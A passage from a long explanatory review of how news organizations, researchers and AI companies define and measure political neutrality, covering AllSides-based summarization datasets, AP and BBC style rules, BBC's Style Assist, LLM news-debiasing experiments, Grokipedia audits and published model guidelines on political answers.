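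To check the measure, the researchers asked graduate students which of two summaries was more biased. The majority agreed with the arousal score on 80 percent of 50 pairs; guessing would give 50 percent. The students came from countries such as Canada, China, Iran and Poland, and all said they had no leaning in American politics. That reduces the risk of partisan judgments, but as with Stanford's "neutral" students watching the news from Beirut, people without a stake can miss a slant that an interested reader would notice. For example, someone who has never followed American abortion politics may not know that "pro-life" and "anti-abortion" are contested terms.

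Lee and colleagues aimed to combine articles from different sides rather than create a gold standard of neutrality because, they write, journalists can never guarantee freedom from bias. But the training loss falls as the model's words approach AllSides' words, just as it would if the summaries were a gold standard.

### The same company at every step

*Multi-document Summarization through Multi-document Event Relation Graph Reasoning in LLMs* (Lei and Huang, 2025) called NeuS the only dataset available for this task. Lei and Huang used a version with 2,452 roundups for training and 307 each for development and testing. Their method first maps the events in the three articles, including which events more than one article reports and where an article passes moral judgment on an event. It then gives the language model this map along with the articles.

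The idea is to separate the shared story from what one side has added. BASIL's annotators similarly accepted a detail as relevant if another outlet had reported it. In 2017, a federal appeals court refused to reinstate Trump's ban on travel from seven mostly Muslim countries. The right-leaning article included Vice President Pence's promise to use "all legal means" to protect Americans, while the left-leaning one described Trump as challenging constitutional limits on presidential power. With the map, the model wrote only that a court had blocked the ban and denied the request to reinstate it.

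Lei and Huang present this as a success. It is accurate and close to AllSides' summary, but it doesn't explain why anybody wanted or opposed the ban, and those arguments were much of the news. Without the map, the model had written that a judge in Seattle blocked the order. Lei and Huang classify this as an invention that contradicts the articles, which mention a court in San Francisco. In fact a Seattle judge had blocked the order, and the San Francisco court then declined to lift the block.

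For bias in content, Lei and Huang trained a classifier on articles that an earlier dataset had labeled liberal, center or conservative using AllSides. They define a summary's polarization as the probability that it belongs to either side:

polarization = p(liberal) + p(conservative) = 1 − p(center)

A summary therefore counts as neutral to the extent that the classifier scores it as similar to a Center article. AllSides' *A "Center" Media Bias Rating Doesn't Mean Neutral* (2019) rejects equating Center with neutral, because a Center outlet may lean left on some days and right on others, or leave out important views from both sides. AllSides' judgments underlie the choice of source articles, the reference summaries and the classifier that grades the results, so if all three share a mistake, a summary that repeats it would still score well.

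Two human raters also judged summaries of 50 roundups, with substantial agreement (kappa 0.67). In the table, "complete" and "nothing invented" are their ratings, out of 100. ROUGE-2 counts pairs of adjacent words shared with AllSides.

| Model | Polarization | ROUGE-2 | Complete | Nothing invented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeuS-Title | 38.5 | 18.9 | 68 | 72 |
| GPT-4, no training | 75.9 | 16.5 | 97 | 90 |
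| Llama 2, trained on AllSides summaries | 30.3 | 19.3 | 74 | 68 |
| The same, with the event map | 27.9 | 22.3 | 87 | 84 |

GPT-4 has the lowest ROUGE-2 score in this table but the best human ratings for completeness and accuracy. Lei and Huang explain that the raters compared each summary with the source articles, while ROUGE compares it with the AllSides text. A developer who went by ROUGE-2 alone would have chosen NeuS-Title, which missed important content in nearly a third of cases.

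Lei and Huang conclude from GPT-4's high polarization that even powerful models carry ideological bias into their summaries. However, their prompt only asked GPT-4 to summarize the text and never mentioned neutrality, so GPT-4 may have just reported what the partisan articles contained. The raters scored it 79 out of 100 for freedom from slanted information, not far below the best system's 90, and a much smaller difference than the classifier measured.

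The results for GPT-3.5, an earlier OpenAI model, show a similar pattern. Its polarization was 77 with the plain prompt, 44 when the prompt included one roundup with its AllSides summary to imitate, and 32 when the model also had to work out the event relations first. Adding the single example accounts for about three-quarters of the total drop. A model can learn from one example that the expected answer is short and dry, but it can't learn much about American politics. A better comparison would have been to ask GPT-4 for a neutral summary in plain words, and an experiment today would use a far more capable model.

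### What two sides leave out

The AllSides format works best when a dispute has two main sides and the left and right outlets represent them well. Brechter told CJR that the company's system was "too confined to the left/right binary" and that it was developing a tool to present up to about ten positions on an issue. For example, if both parties' leaders support a military aid package that pacifists and some libertarians oppose, and the left, center and right articles all quote supporters, even a careful summary will make the aid look uncontroversial. AllSides acknowledges that its rating panels may lack, for example, a libertarian or a progressive Democrat.

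The format has a different weakness when one side is wrong about a fact. Suppose a left-leaning outlet reports that a bill cuts a program by $2 billion, a right-leaning one reports that it cuts nothing, and the text of the bill supports the first. A summary that reports this as a disagreement would be balanced but not proportionate to the evidence. Writing a better one requires reading the bill, which AllSides' small team usually doesn't do.

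Lee and colleagues also dropped every roundup that lacked an article from one of the three groups. Their design required this, but the cut removed the stories that one side had ignored, which AllSides publishes as "lopsided" roundups with a note on the gap in coverage. These stories would have been useful for teaching a model about bias by omission. AllSides' *We Rated Our Own Bias* (2025) reports that about 12 percent of roundups in the first half of 2025 had no Center article, partly because fewer outlets now qualify as Center.

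The center also moves. AllSides rated the AP Center in August 2020, then Lean Left, then Left in late 2024, and since May 2026 Lean Left again. An AP story from early 2020 could serve as the center article in a training example, while a similar one today would represent the left. AP's reporting may have changed, or the panelists' expectations may have, or both. In AllSides' *AP’s Bias Shifts from Left to Lean Left, But Barely* (2026), the six ratings since late 2024 range from −3.72 to −2.03, with both extremes coming from surveys of the public. (The AP is also a client of AllSides, according to CJR, though its ratings give no sign of favoritism.)

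A further complication for a new dataset is that AllSides editors now sometimes start from a draft by the company's own AI tool (Gable and Brechter, 2025, *How the AllSides News Team Uses AI*). Staff revise each draft before publication and disclose the tool's use in a note to readers. Anyone collecting roundups for training could use that note to separate out the summaries that people wrote from scratch.

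### One word, thousands of articles

Summary writers choose their words story by story, while a style guide's editors decide once for every story in which a word comes up. In April 2013, the AP dropped "illegal immigrant" except in essential quotations. Within weeks, the Columbia Journalism Review reported, the Chicago Tribune, the Los Angeles Times and USA Today had followed the AP's lead.

The AP presented the change as a matter of consistency. Its editors had been removing labels for people elsewhere, writing "diagnosed with schizophrenia" instead of "schizophrenic", and they decided to apply the same principle to immigration. They kept their ban on "undocumented" because it was imprecise. According to the AP statement, which Tucson Weekly reprinted, a person may have plenty of documents and lack only those required for legal residence.

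These are reasonable arguments, but newspapers don't always apply the first one. They still write "burglar" and "fugitive", which also label people by what they did. A defender of the AP could reply that a court has usually convicted the burglar, while a reporter may call someone an illegal immigrant before any judge has looked at the case.

Judicial Watch, a conservative campaign group, called the decision media self-censorship, and the Columbia Journalism Review thought it looked like a concession to immigrants' advocates. One advocate, the journalist Jose Antonio Vargas, had revealed that he lacked legal status and had publicly asked the AP to stop using the old term. The AP had defended that term only six months before the decision, according to iMediaEthics' *People are not illegal, Only their actions*. Some people also find the advocates' preferred term, "undocumented immigrant", disingenuous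 because it suggests that nobody has broken a law, according to *Politics of immigration* (2013), a blog post from the American Immigration Lawyers Association.

Economist Milena Djourelova used the AP's ban on "illegal immigrant" as a natural experiment. Many local outlets print AP stories with little or no change, so the ban should have affected them more than outlets that rely on their own reporters. The working paper, *Media persuasion through slanted language*, reports that articles with the phrase fell by 28 percent in AP-reliant outlets relative to others. The published version, *Persuasion through Slanted Language* (2023), reports that people exposed to the change through local media became significantly less supportive of restrictive immigration policies. The effect was stronger among moderates and in places with few immigrants, and it didn't extend to other political issues.

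So the choice of term affected readers' opinions, at least on immigration. But this doesn't show which term was neutral, because Djourelova measured the difference between reading news with more of the old phrase and reading news with less of it. The old phrase may have pushed readers toward restriction, the replacements may have pushed them away from it, or both. An editor could see the ban as a correction or a new slant, depending on which explanation they believed.

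The ban also had limited reach. Pew Research Center's *’Illegal,’ ’undocumented,’ ’unauthorized’* reports that "illegal immigrant" was still the phrase newspapers used most often after several large newsrooms had restricted it. Define American's *Study* (2022), a summary of research by Vargas's advocacy group and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, reports that major newspapers' use of "dehumanizing" labels for immigrants has risen steadily since 2014. This is compatible with Djourelova's result, which compares two groups of outlets and would hold even if usage rose in both. The big papers also have their own reporters and rely less on AP copy.

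### From the archive to the model

News archives carry these decisions into training data. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy (2026) asked four major AI models about 2,267 Canadian news stories with web search turned off. For stories that predated the end of a model's training, 74 percent of the answers showed at least partial knowledge, which is consistent with the models having learned from news reports.

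Suppose a model's training data includes 1,000 passages that refer to immigrants without legal status, and 600 of them use "illegal immigrant". If a style change replaces the phrase in 28 percent of those 600, 432 still use it. As with the ten annotators who split six to four, the model's probability for the phrase matches its share of the examples, so it falls from 0.60 to about 0.43. This can happen even if nobody at the AI company has an opinion on immigration or knows about the AP's rule.

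The effect should work this way in theory, but nobody appears to have measured it. Djourelova studied newspapers and their readers, and the Canadian audit tested whether models knew about events, not which words they preferred. No major AI developer has publicly reported training a model to follow the AP Stylebook. Later training on human ratings or company policy could also override what a model learned from newspapers.

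### Two words that governments care about

In January 2025, President Trump ordered the federal government to call the Gulf of Mexico the "Gulf of America". The AP kept the old name in its stories while mentioning the new one. It explained that it serves readers around the world and that other countries need not recognize the order. It did adopt his change of Denali back to Mount McKinley, because that mountain lies entirely within the United States.

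The AP's rule is coherent because it accepts a government's authority to name places on its own territory but not shared waters. Supporters of the new name can answer that it is official in the United States, where most of the AP's member newspapers publish, and that declining to use it is also political. The White House went further and barred the AP from certain events (Poynter, 2025). Fox News and Newsmax, which AllSides rates Right, signed a letter opposing the exclusion, according to AllSides' *AP Blog Posts*.

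The AP sued in February 2025. In April a federal judge ruled that the White House could not exclude the agency because of its choice of words. In June an appeals panel let the White House keep the AP out of the Oval Office and other small spaces while the appeal continued. The lawsuit concerns access and free speech, so even a final ruling would not establish which name is neutral. A dataset with a single gold label would still have to choose one name, though an answer written for a reader would do better to give both, as the AP does.

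The BBC, Britain's public broadcaster, has a comparable rule for "terrorist". Its journalists generally don't call a group terrorist in their own voice, but they may quote others who do. After Hamas attacked Israel in October 2023, John Simpson, the BBC's world affairs editor, defended the practice. He said that the word expresses moral condemnation, and that the BBC's job is to report what happened and let the audience judge. British ministers were among those who objected. The United Kingdom had banned Hamas as a terrorist organization, and the critics considered the deliberate killing of civilians terrorism by any ordinary definition.

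Both positions have some merit. "Gunmen killed more than a thousand people, most of them civilians" gives the reader more information than "terrorists attacked", and it doesn't depend on anyone's list of banned groups. But a broadcaster that avoids an accurate word because one side dislikes it can understate what happened. The BBC compromises by attributing the word, for example by reporting that the British government classes Hamas as a terrorist organization. A model can learn that pattern from enough BBC articles, but the arousal score in NeuS doesn't distinguish an attributed "terrorist" from one in the reporter's own voice.

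### The BBC's Style Assist

The BBC is the clearest case of a newsroom training a model on its house style. Its head of AI research told Fortune (2024) that the research department had been fine-tuning an open-source language model on the BBC's own data for "a very long time". In June 2025 the BBC announced a public trial of Style Assist, which rewrites stories from the Local Democracy Reporting Service. The BBC funds this service, which employs around 150 reporters at local newspapers to cover councils and other public bodies.

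The reporters file more than 250 stories a day, and the BBC leaves many of them unused, partly because each can take half an hour to adapt. In *BBC to launch new Generative AI pilots to support news production*, Talfan Davies (2025) describes how a local story goes into the BBC's system, Style Assist redrafts it in BBC style, and a senior BBC journalist checks the draft for accuracy and clarity before publication. Newsrooms in Wales and the east of England were the first to try it.

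Talfan Davies writes that the model had "read" thousands of BBC articles, which were written by journalists who were supposed to be following the BBC's style guide. The BBC has not said which articles it used, or that the guide itself was part of the training material.

Mediahuis, a European newspaper publisher, explains why a newsroom might prefer fine-tuning a model to prompting it. A prompt has to spell out every requirement, such as three sentences at most and no quotations. With fine-tuning, an editor supplies a hundred good summaries and the model learns the pattern, including habits that even experienced headline writers find hard to put into words. But nobody has approved those habits as rules. If a paper's reporters tend to quote the council before its critics, a model trained on their stories will probably do the same.

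A newspaper's archive also lags behind its style guide. Suppose a paper changed its term for a group of people two years ago and trains a model on ten years of articles, with equal numbers from each year. 80% of the examples will use the old term, so the model will tend to use a word the paper's editors have banned. The developer can drop or rewrite the older articles, but only after noticing the problem. If the rule were written in the prompt instead, an editor could update it by changing one line.

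Results from Style Assist are promising but incomplete. Cooper (2025) reports in *Accuracy, trust, and style* that by November 2025 the tool had been through several trials, and that the BBC was building it into its production system and expected to offer it to journalists that year. Independent assessors had checked 2,400 AI-generated sentences to see whether the source material supported each claim, but Cooper doesn't give the share that failed. The BBC also developed measures of flow, structure, tone and clarity, but Cooper mentions no measure of whether a rewrite had shifted the balance between the people quoted.

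That would be worth measuring, because adapting a story includes cutting it. Suppose a council approves a housing plan, and the local reporter quotes the council leader, a developer and two residents who object. A draft that drops one resident could be accurate in every sentence and still favor the council. The senior journalist would notice this only by comparing the draft with the original, and the longer that takes, the less time the tool saves.

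In a separate project, Cooper's team at the BBC is working on a checker for the news style guide, which has more than 1,200 rules that journalists are supposed to check their articles against. The checker combines simple pattern matching with AI. Pattern matching suits a rule about capital letters, but it suits a rule about "terrorist" less well because the software has to work out who is speaking.

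Cooper also describes a newer BBC model for rewriting, headlines, tagging and summaries, which was still in development in late 2025. For this model, the BBC plans to let its editorial guidelines, which cover impartiality as well as accuracy, "directly shape the AI output". The methods include preference learning, in which a model learns from choices between pairs of outputs, and "constitutional alignment", which generally means training a model to follow written principles. The trained model could also grade text from other AI systems for tone and compliance with BBC standards.

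## Language models as rewriters of partisan news

The BBC could train Style Assist on thousands of its own articles. A developer without such an archive can give a general-purpose language model a slanted text and ask for a neutral one. Nobody writes a reference text in this case, so the model's standard for neutral wording comes from its earlier training and the prompt. Without a reference text to compare against, the developer also needs another way to judge the rewrite. Researchers have tried using news editors, crowdworkers, partisan readers and other models as judges.

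### Two editors grade the rewrites

In an early test, Schlicht, Altiok and colleagues (2024, *Pitfalls of Conversational LLMs on News Debiasing*) told three chatbots of the time to make 50 news sentences unbiased without changing their meaning. BABE's annotators had labeled all 50 sentences biased. For comparison, the researchers fine-tuned T5, a smaller model, on the Wiki Neutrality Corpus. Two experienced news editors evaluated the 200 rewrites. One editor graded each rewrite from 1 to 3 on five criteria, the other reviewed the grades, and they discussed disagreements. The table gives the share of rewrites that got the top grade.

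| Criterion | T5, trained on Wikipedia edits | Llama 2 | ChatGPT | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias removed | 34% | 86% | 84% | 62% |
| All facts still present | 78% | 16% | 38% | 24% |
| Meaning preserved | 82% | 26% | 32% | 26% |
| Grammar correct | 46% | 90% | 98% | 88% |
| Author's style kept | 78% | 10% | 2% | 8% |

T5's good grades for facts, meaning and style are weak evidence of skill, because a model that returned every sentence unchanged would get top grades on all three. The chatbots still got bad grades. GPT-4 kept all the facts in only a quarter of its rewrites, so a newsroom would have had to check every one.

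One of the sentences reported that most state and local officials had "blind-sided" the Trump administration by agreeing to accept refugees. GPT-4 wrote that most of them had "chosen to accept refugees". "Blind-sided" is a hostile word, but it also conveys that the decision surprised the administration, which GPT-4's version leaves out. An editor could have written "To the administration's surprise, most officials agreed to accept refugees." GPT-4 also changed a sentence about the "ultimate power" of carrying a firearm to one about "a significant level of potential force", although the original wasn't biased against anyone. Llama 2 changed "Wilkens" to "Judge Wilkens". The title was accurate but wasn't in the original sentence, so the model had probably memorized it.

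Schlicht and colleagues also had the chatbots grade the rewrites by the same criteria. Cohen's kappa between the chatbots and the editors ranged from −0.05 to 0.20, so their agreement was close to what chance would produce. Kappa exaggerates the disagreement about grammar, because it is always zero when one judge gives every text the same grade. But the disagreement about facts was substantial. The chatbots usually gave the top grade, while the editors gave it to only 39 percent of the rewrites.

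These models date from 2022 and 2023, and current ones presumably lose fewer facts. But neutral rewriting still requires a judgment about whether "blind-sided" disparages the officials or reports a fact.

### When "bias" means one kind of bias

Kuo, Chu and colleagues (2025) worked on a larger scale in *Neutralizing the Narrative*, using more than 30,000 crime articles from five American outlets, from the Daily Beast to Fox News. Six models rated paragraphs as unbiased, moderately biased or extremely biased. GPT-4o mini did best, agreeing with the majority of five human annotators 92.5 percent of the time.

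That figure, together with the kappa of 0.72, implies that about 84 percent of the paragraphs had the same label, presumably "unbiased". If so, a program that called every paragraph unbiased would have been right about 84 percent of the time. The annotators could also see the model's score and reasons when they gave their own, which may have raised agreement further.

The researchers then had GPT-4o mini rewrite the biased paragraphs with three different prompts. The first covered only the journalist's own words. The second also had the model paraphrase biased quotations, and the third called for more abstract language throughout. With the third and best prompt, human annotators found no remaining bias in 44.8 percent of the extremely biased paragraphs, compared with 32.1 percent for the first prompt. GPT-4o mini also graded the rewrites, and it rated 86.4 percent of those from the best prompt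 as free of bias.

A developer who relied on that automated judge would have thought the bias was nearly gone, when people still saw it in more than half of the paragraphs. In the MBIAS study, by contrast, GPT-4 graded its own drafts harshly, so a model's grades for its own work can evidently be too high or too low.

"Bias" in this study meant only racial or religious bias in reporting on crime. The detection instructions excluded every other kind, so a paragraph that smeared a mayor would have passed as unbiased. The third prompt shows how much a rewriter can remove in the name of neutrality. Its suggested replacement for a statement that someone used racial slurs against a particular group is "The individual made inappropriate comments," and it steers the model away from motives that involve prejudice. If a man shouted anti-Muslim slurs while beating a worshipper outside a mosque, a rewrite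 that followed the prompt would report an assault by someone who made inappropriate comments, and readers would not learn that it may have been a hate crime.

Kuo and colleagues defend this treatment of quotations by assuming that the tool is for people sensitive to biased language from any source. They also have the model drop the quotation marks when it paraphrases. This is more honest than changing the words inside them, as one of the UnBias-Plus training rewrites did. The design is reasonable for a browser extension that readers choose to install, but the rewritten paragraphs would make poor training data, because a model trained on them would also learn to obscure why a crime happened.

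### Ten headlines, two prompts

Unlike these two studies, *Can AI Debias the News?* (Feroz and Kunst, 2026) tested whether people who distrust a text will trust the rewrite. Feroz and Kunst preregistered two experiments, publishing their hypotheses and planned analyses in advance. They started with 20 recent opinion headlines from MSNBC, a liberal American news channel, each with a one-sentence description. They chose the ten that a separate group of conservatives trusted least and had OpenAI's o3-mini model rewrite them. Each participant saw every headline in either its original or its rewritten form, chosen at random.

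In the first experiment, the researchers told the model only to replace emotional words with milder synonyms. They recruited 179 Republicans and analyzed the answers of 176. The new wording raised trust by 0.05 points on a 7-point scale, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. It also had no significant effect on how biased or complete the headlines seemed, or on how willing people were to consider the opinion.

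In the second experiment, the researchers let the model rephrase whole sentences and asked it for a version that "aligns with a conservative communication style". The participants were 176 conservatives and 172 liberals. Conservatives' trust rose by 0.37 points, and the bias they perceived fell by 0.34 points on a scale from 0 to 6. They also found the headlines slightly more complete. Liberals' trust rose by 0.16 points and none of their other ratings got significantly worse, although the researchers had worried that liberals would resent the weaker wording.

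One headline shows what the two prompts did:

| Version | Headline |
|---|---|
| Original | "Trump's new attack on the Civil Rights Act is a license to discriminate" |
| Milder words | "Trump's new criticism of the Civil Rights Act is a permission to discriminate" |
| Rephrased | "Trump's recent stance on the Civil Rights Act viewed as permitting discrimination" |

Swapping words kept the accusation and introduced a mistake, because "criticism" suggests that Trump had only spoken against the law, when the article was about an executive order. The rephrased headline turns the accusation into an opinion without saying whose it is, which Wikipedia's editors discourage. The bigger problem is in its description, which says that the White House "intends to simplify hiring regulations" and that this "could permit" discrimination. The original said that the White House was making it easier for businesses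 to discriminate. It didn't mention any intention to simplify regulations, and the researchers had told the model not to add facts.

Other conservatives compared each rewrite with its original and judged that a factual claim had changed in 38.1 percent of comparisons for the rephrased versions and 24 percent for the word swaps. Feroz and Kunst report that the effects held when they adjusted for how similar each pair was in meaning. But the two versions of a headline share one similarity score, and participants saw one of the two at random, so the adjustment could hardly have changed the estimated difference between them. Measuring the effect separately for headlines whose facts changed and those whose facts did not would be more informative.

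### Neutral for one audience

Feroz and Kunst conclude that partisan readers react more to the framing of an argument than to single words. That may be right, and it suggests that the hostile media effect doesn't come entirely from the reader. However, the second prompt allowed deeper edits than the first and also specified a conservative style, so conservatives may have trusted the new headlines because they were less slanted or because they sounded more like conservative writing. A third prompt that allowed the same edits without mentioning conservatives would help separate the two explanations.

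One could still call the rephrased headlines neutral. MSNBC's columnists write largely for liberals, so a shift toward conservative style could bring a headline closer to the middle. Liberals, too, trusted the rephrased headlines slightly more. If "neutral" means acceptable to all sides, the rephrased headlines were more neutral than the originals.

But the prompt doesn't tell the model to stop in the middle, and the direction of the rewrite depends on the audience the developer has in mind. Suppose Fox News had headlined the same order "Trump ends forced diversity hiring", and a developer asked for a version in a liberal communication style. The model might produce "Trump order seen as weakening protections for minority applicants". Both rewrites would count as debiased but describe the same order differently, and someone building a dataset would have to pick one. "More acceptable to conservatives"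 is a more accurate description of the second experiment's rewrites than "neutral".

Readers' acceptance of a headline also doesn't show that it is true. If the order does make discrimination easier, "could permit" understates its effect. If it doesn't, the original headline was wrong and the softer version is an improvement. Feroz and Kunst acknowledge that they reduced the cues that put conservatives off, which is different from making the account more accurate. They warn that the same method could make readers more receptive to false headlines.

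They also tested whether a model could stand in for the readers. They simulated each participant by giving the model that person's age, gender, race and attitudes and having it rate the same headlines. In the first experiment, the simulated conservatives rated the word swaps 0.44 points less biased, compared with a statistically insignificant 0.09 among real conservatives. In the second, the figures were 0.96 for simulated conservatives and 0.34 for real ones.

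Simulated readers based on five other OpenAI models also reported benefits from the word swaps that human readers had not. GPT-5, the newest model, overestimated the effects of rephrasing the most on three of the four measures, and three of the six models predicted a backlash among liberals that did not occur. The models also predicted the largest effect among strong partisans, but among real readers it was largest for those with little trust in the media. A developer who used simulated readers as the reward in reinforcement learning could therefore train a model to make word swaps that don't matter to real conservatives.

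### Whose judgment AutoJourn applies

AutoJourn, the demonstration system that Ghosh and colleagues built, combines several of these methods. It turns a discussion on Reddit, a social media site, into a news article, flags the biased sentences and offers neutral replacements. At each step it applies somebody's judgment about what is fair:

| Step | What happens | Whose judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting views | GPT-4o lists opinions for and against each topic in the discussion | Reddit users, as GPT-4o interprets them |
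| Writing | GPT-4o merges the two sides and expands the summary into an article | The developers, who require equal representation, and OpenAI, which trained the model |
| Flagging | A detector trained on BABE marks biased sentences | The master's students who labeled BABE |
| Rewriting | BART or T5 rewrites each marked sentence | The Wikipedia editors whose corrections trained it |
| Fallback | A GPT model rewrites sentences that the smaller model did not neutralize enough | OpenAI and the developers who wrote the prompt |
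| Scoring | The detector compares its readings before and after | The master's students again |

The rule of equal representation gives each position the same space, regardless of how many people hold it. If 40 people in a discussion accept that a vaccine is safe and two deny it, the view of those two gets half of the summary.

The detector and the rewriter are also poorly matched. A rewriter trained on the Wikipedia editors' small changes of wording may be unable to fix a sentence if the students would object to what it claims. The sentence then goes to the GPT model, so the model with the least documented standard handles the hardest cases.

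The published examples come from an article about trade between the United States and China. The system changed "these contentious dynamics" to "these dynamics", and "a careful blend" of diplomacy and other measures to "a blend". Neither original phrase favors either country. Anyone would call a trade war contentious, so the first change makes the sentence less informative without making it fairer. The detector had given the original version of that sentence a bias probability of 0.87.

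The detector's scores fell by 91.5 percent on average with the fallback, which would take a sentence from 0.87 to about 0.07, and by 84.7 percent with BART alone. But AutoJourn uses the same detector to choose sentences and to score the rewrites, so these reductions mainly show that AutoJourn can lower its own detector's scores. The students whose labels were used to train the detector never saw the rewrites. Users can compare the two versions of a sentence and choose whether to replace the original.

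### An encyclopedia by Grok

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has applied a model's judgment to an entire encyclopedia. In October 2025 it launched Grokipedia, whose articles come from its language model, Grok. Musk had called Wikipedia an extension of "legacy media propaganda" and promised the whole truth instead.

The best evidence of how xAI made Grokipedia is the articles themselves. Triedman and Mantzarlis (2025), in *What did Elon change?*, downloaded nearly all of the roughly 885,000 articles online at launch and compared them with Wikipedia's. Of these, 56 percent carried a notice that they were adapted from Wikipedia, along with a public log of Grok's edits. Articles with the notice averaged 0.90 on a passage-by-passage measure of how close they were in meaning to Wikipedia's, where 1 is identical, and those without it averaged 0.77.

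Some articles without the notice also copied Wikipedia, including one about an Indian power station that reproduced the mistake "Commissioned on 1996". Much of Grokipedia therefore started as the work of Wikipedia's editors, which it was supposed to correct. Its articles on elected officials and controversial topics differed most from Wikipedia's, so Grok's own contribution is largest on the subjects where neutrality is most disputed.

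Grok also chose different sources. About 5.5 percent of Grokipedia's articles cited at least one site that Wikipedia's editors have blacklisted, compared with 0.6 percent of Wikipedia's. Wikipedia was bound to do well by its own list, and Triedman works part-time for a branch of the organization that runs Wikipedia. But Wikipedia also did better on reliability scores from outside Wikipedia, with 27 percent of its citations going to the more reliable sites, compared with 21 percent of Grokipedia's. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2025), in *Epistemic Substitution*, later compared 200 articles on core topics, collected in September 2026, and found that Grokipedia still cited proportionally fewer academic and news sources.

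More sources can also be an advantage. Adair (2026), in *Elon Musk's Grokipedia is littered with mistakes*, finds many errors in Grokipedia but credits it with turning up obscure details that Wikipedia's editors could learn from.

Readers can suggest corrections to Grokipedia, but Grok reviews them, whereas Wikipedia's readers can edit articles themselves. According to *Grokipedia ne répond plus* (Guyot, 2026), Grokipedia changed no articles after April 24, 2026, and suggestions piled up without review. Readers apparently had no way to get mistakes fixed during the pause. By the end of September, Grok had started checking some articles and processing suggestions again, according to *Aylarca sessiz kalan Grokipedia yeniden uyandı* (CHIP Online, 2026).

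### Four models grade both encyclopedias

*Grokipedia vs Wikipedia*, the July 2026 audit, tested whether Grok's version was more neutral, using articles from both encyclopedias about 1,394 politicians from 145 countries. Four models, including Grok, rated each article separately on a scale from "strongly biased against" the politician to "strongly biased in favor". The table shows the share of articles that each model rated fully neutral.

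| Judge | Grokipedia | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15% | 35% |
| Grok 4 | 66% | 70% |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 79% | 87% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 84% | 90% |

All four judges rated Wikipedia articles neutral more often than Grokipedia articles, but they differed greatly in how strict they were. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.42 for the Wikipedia articles and 0.38 for the Grokipedia articles, about the same as among BABE's students. All four gave the same rating to 34 percent of the Wikipedia articles and 14 percent of the Grokipedia articles.

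Because the judges agree so little, the audit can't establish what share of Grokipedia is biased. The average across the judges is 39 percent, but Claude's ratings alone would put it at 85 percent and DeepSeek's at 16. The comparison between the two encyclopedias is more reliable, because each judge applied its own standard to both. If one judge rates every article a step more harshly than another, their alpha will be low, but they will still agree on which encyclopedia is worse.

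The four judge models could still all be wrong in the same way. They were probably all trained on Wikipedia, and they may rate its style as neutral because they saw so much of it in training. The audit also took its definition of neutrality from Wikipedia's policy. The researchers reran a sample without the definition, but that can't rule out a preference the models acquired in training. Length may also affect the ratings, since Grokipedia's articles tend to be longer and a longer article has more places for a judge to find praise. The researchers did not compare the ratings with human judgments. They could do so by having people with different politics grade a few hundred passages of equal length, without telling them which encyclopedia each came from.

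The most convincing result concerns the kind of politician each encyclopedia favors. The researchers used experts' scores for the politicians' parties on nine issues, and estimated the effect of each issue with the others held constant:

rating = baseline + Σ (effect of issue × party's score on issue) + adjustment for the judge

Ratings run from −2 to 2, and party scores are in standard deviations. Politicians whose parties were one standard deviation further right on economics were rated 0.22 points higher in Grokipedia, with practically no difference in Wikipedia. If the judges saw favoritism in any article about a right-wing politician, the effect should have appeared in both encyclopedias. Wikipedia's articles were slightly more favorable to politicians from parties that support gay rights (0.08), and Grokipedia's were slightly less favorable (−0.10). By these judges' standard, Wikipedia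 does have a mild liberal slant on some social issues, as its critics claim, but Grokipedia has stronger slants. The ratings don't show whether Grokipedia's praise is deserved, because the judges didn't check the articles against the sources.

Some evidence suggests that other models use Grokipedia. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* cites a January 2026 report in the Guardian, a British newspaper, that a ChatGPT model had used Grokipedia as a source in tests. This shows that a chatbot may look up Grokipedia's pages while composing an answer, not that OpenAI trained a model on them. Training on Grokipedia would be easy, however, because Triedman and Mantzarlis have published their copy for other researchers to download. A developer who used that copy would get Wikipedia editors' sentences mixed with Grok's revisions, often without a notice to tell them apart.

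## Rules set by AI companies and governments for political answers

A general-purpose model's standard of neutrality comes partly from rules its maker writes. OpenAI and Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, publish such rules. Since July 2025, the US government has also had a neutrality rule for the language models it buys.

### From a written rule to a reward

In February 2023, when critics were accusing ChatGPT of political bias, OpenAI published part of the guidelines for its reviewers, the people who rated the model's possible answers. On a controversial topic, a good answer would describe the views of various people and movements without siding with any. If a user asked for an argument for using more fossil fuels, the model should write one without qualifiers. The main exception was for ideas and acts that had led to massive loss of life, such as genocide and slavery.

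A reviewer who followed these guidelines would rank a plain argument for fossil fuels above the same argument with a warning about climate change. From many such comparisons, a developer trains a reward model, which learns to give each answer a number. The usual formula is

p(reviewers prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(reward of B − reward of A))

The developer then uses these numbers as the reward in reinforcement learning. No set of guidelines covers every choice of words, so reviewers fill the gaps. Suppose answers A and B are identical, except that A says "undocumented immigrants" and B says "illegal immigrants". The guidelines mention neither term, and 80 percent of reviewers prefer A. A's reward is then higher by ln(0.8/0.2), or 1.39. If the model starts out using both terms equally often and β is 0.5, then in the ideal case training raises the share of "undocumented" to 94 percent. The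 model now uses "illegal" only 6 percent of the time, although 20 percent of reviewers preferred it and nobody at the company decided to make it that rare.

In 2024 OpenAI published the Model Spec, a document describing how it wanted its models to behave. It included the rule "Assume an objective point of view." OpenAI planned to use the document as guidelines for researchers and trainers working on its models, and to explore how far models could learn from it directly.

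Anthropic described a method that year in which Claude does most of the rating. Given a written character trait, Claude writes messages that a user might send related to the trait, produces several answers in line with it, and ranks them by how well they fit (quoted in Willison, 2024). Anthropic trains a preference model, which does the same job as a reward model, on the rankings. People still write and adjust the traits, but if a trait calls for fairness and two answers use different terms for the same immigrants, Claude's ranking determines which term counts as fair.

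### What OpenAI counts as objective

The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) sets different rules for factual and moral questions. On factual questions, the model should emphasize the positions with the strongest scientific support. On moral questions, such as whether euthanasia should be legal, it should generally describe the relevant laws, norms and cultural perspectives without taking a stance. However, it should clearly state that fundamental human rights violations, such as slavery, are wrong.

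If a topic has several significant perspectives, the model should present the strongest arguments for each and give them space in proportion to "their level of acceptance and evidential support". These two measures can conflict. Suppose 40 percent of the public thinks a vaccine causes a disease, but large studies have found no link. In an answer about whether schools should require the vaccine, that view would get 40 percent of the space if judged by acceptance, but only a sentence or two if judged by evidence. Wikipedia's policy avoids this conflict by basing proportion only on what reliable sources have published.

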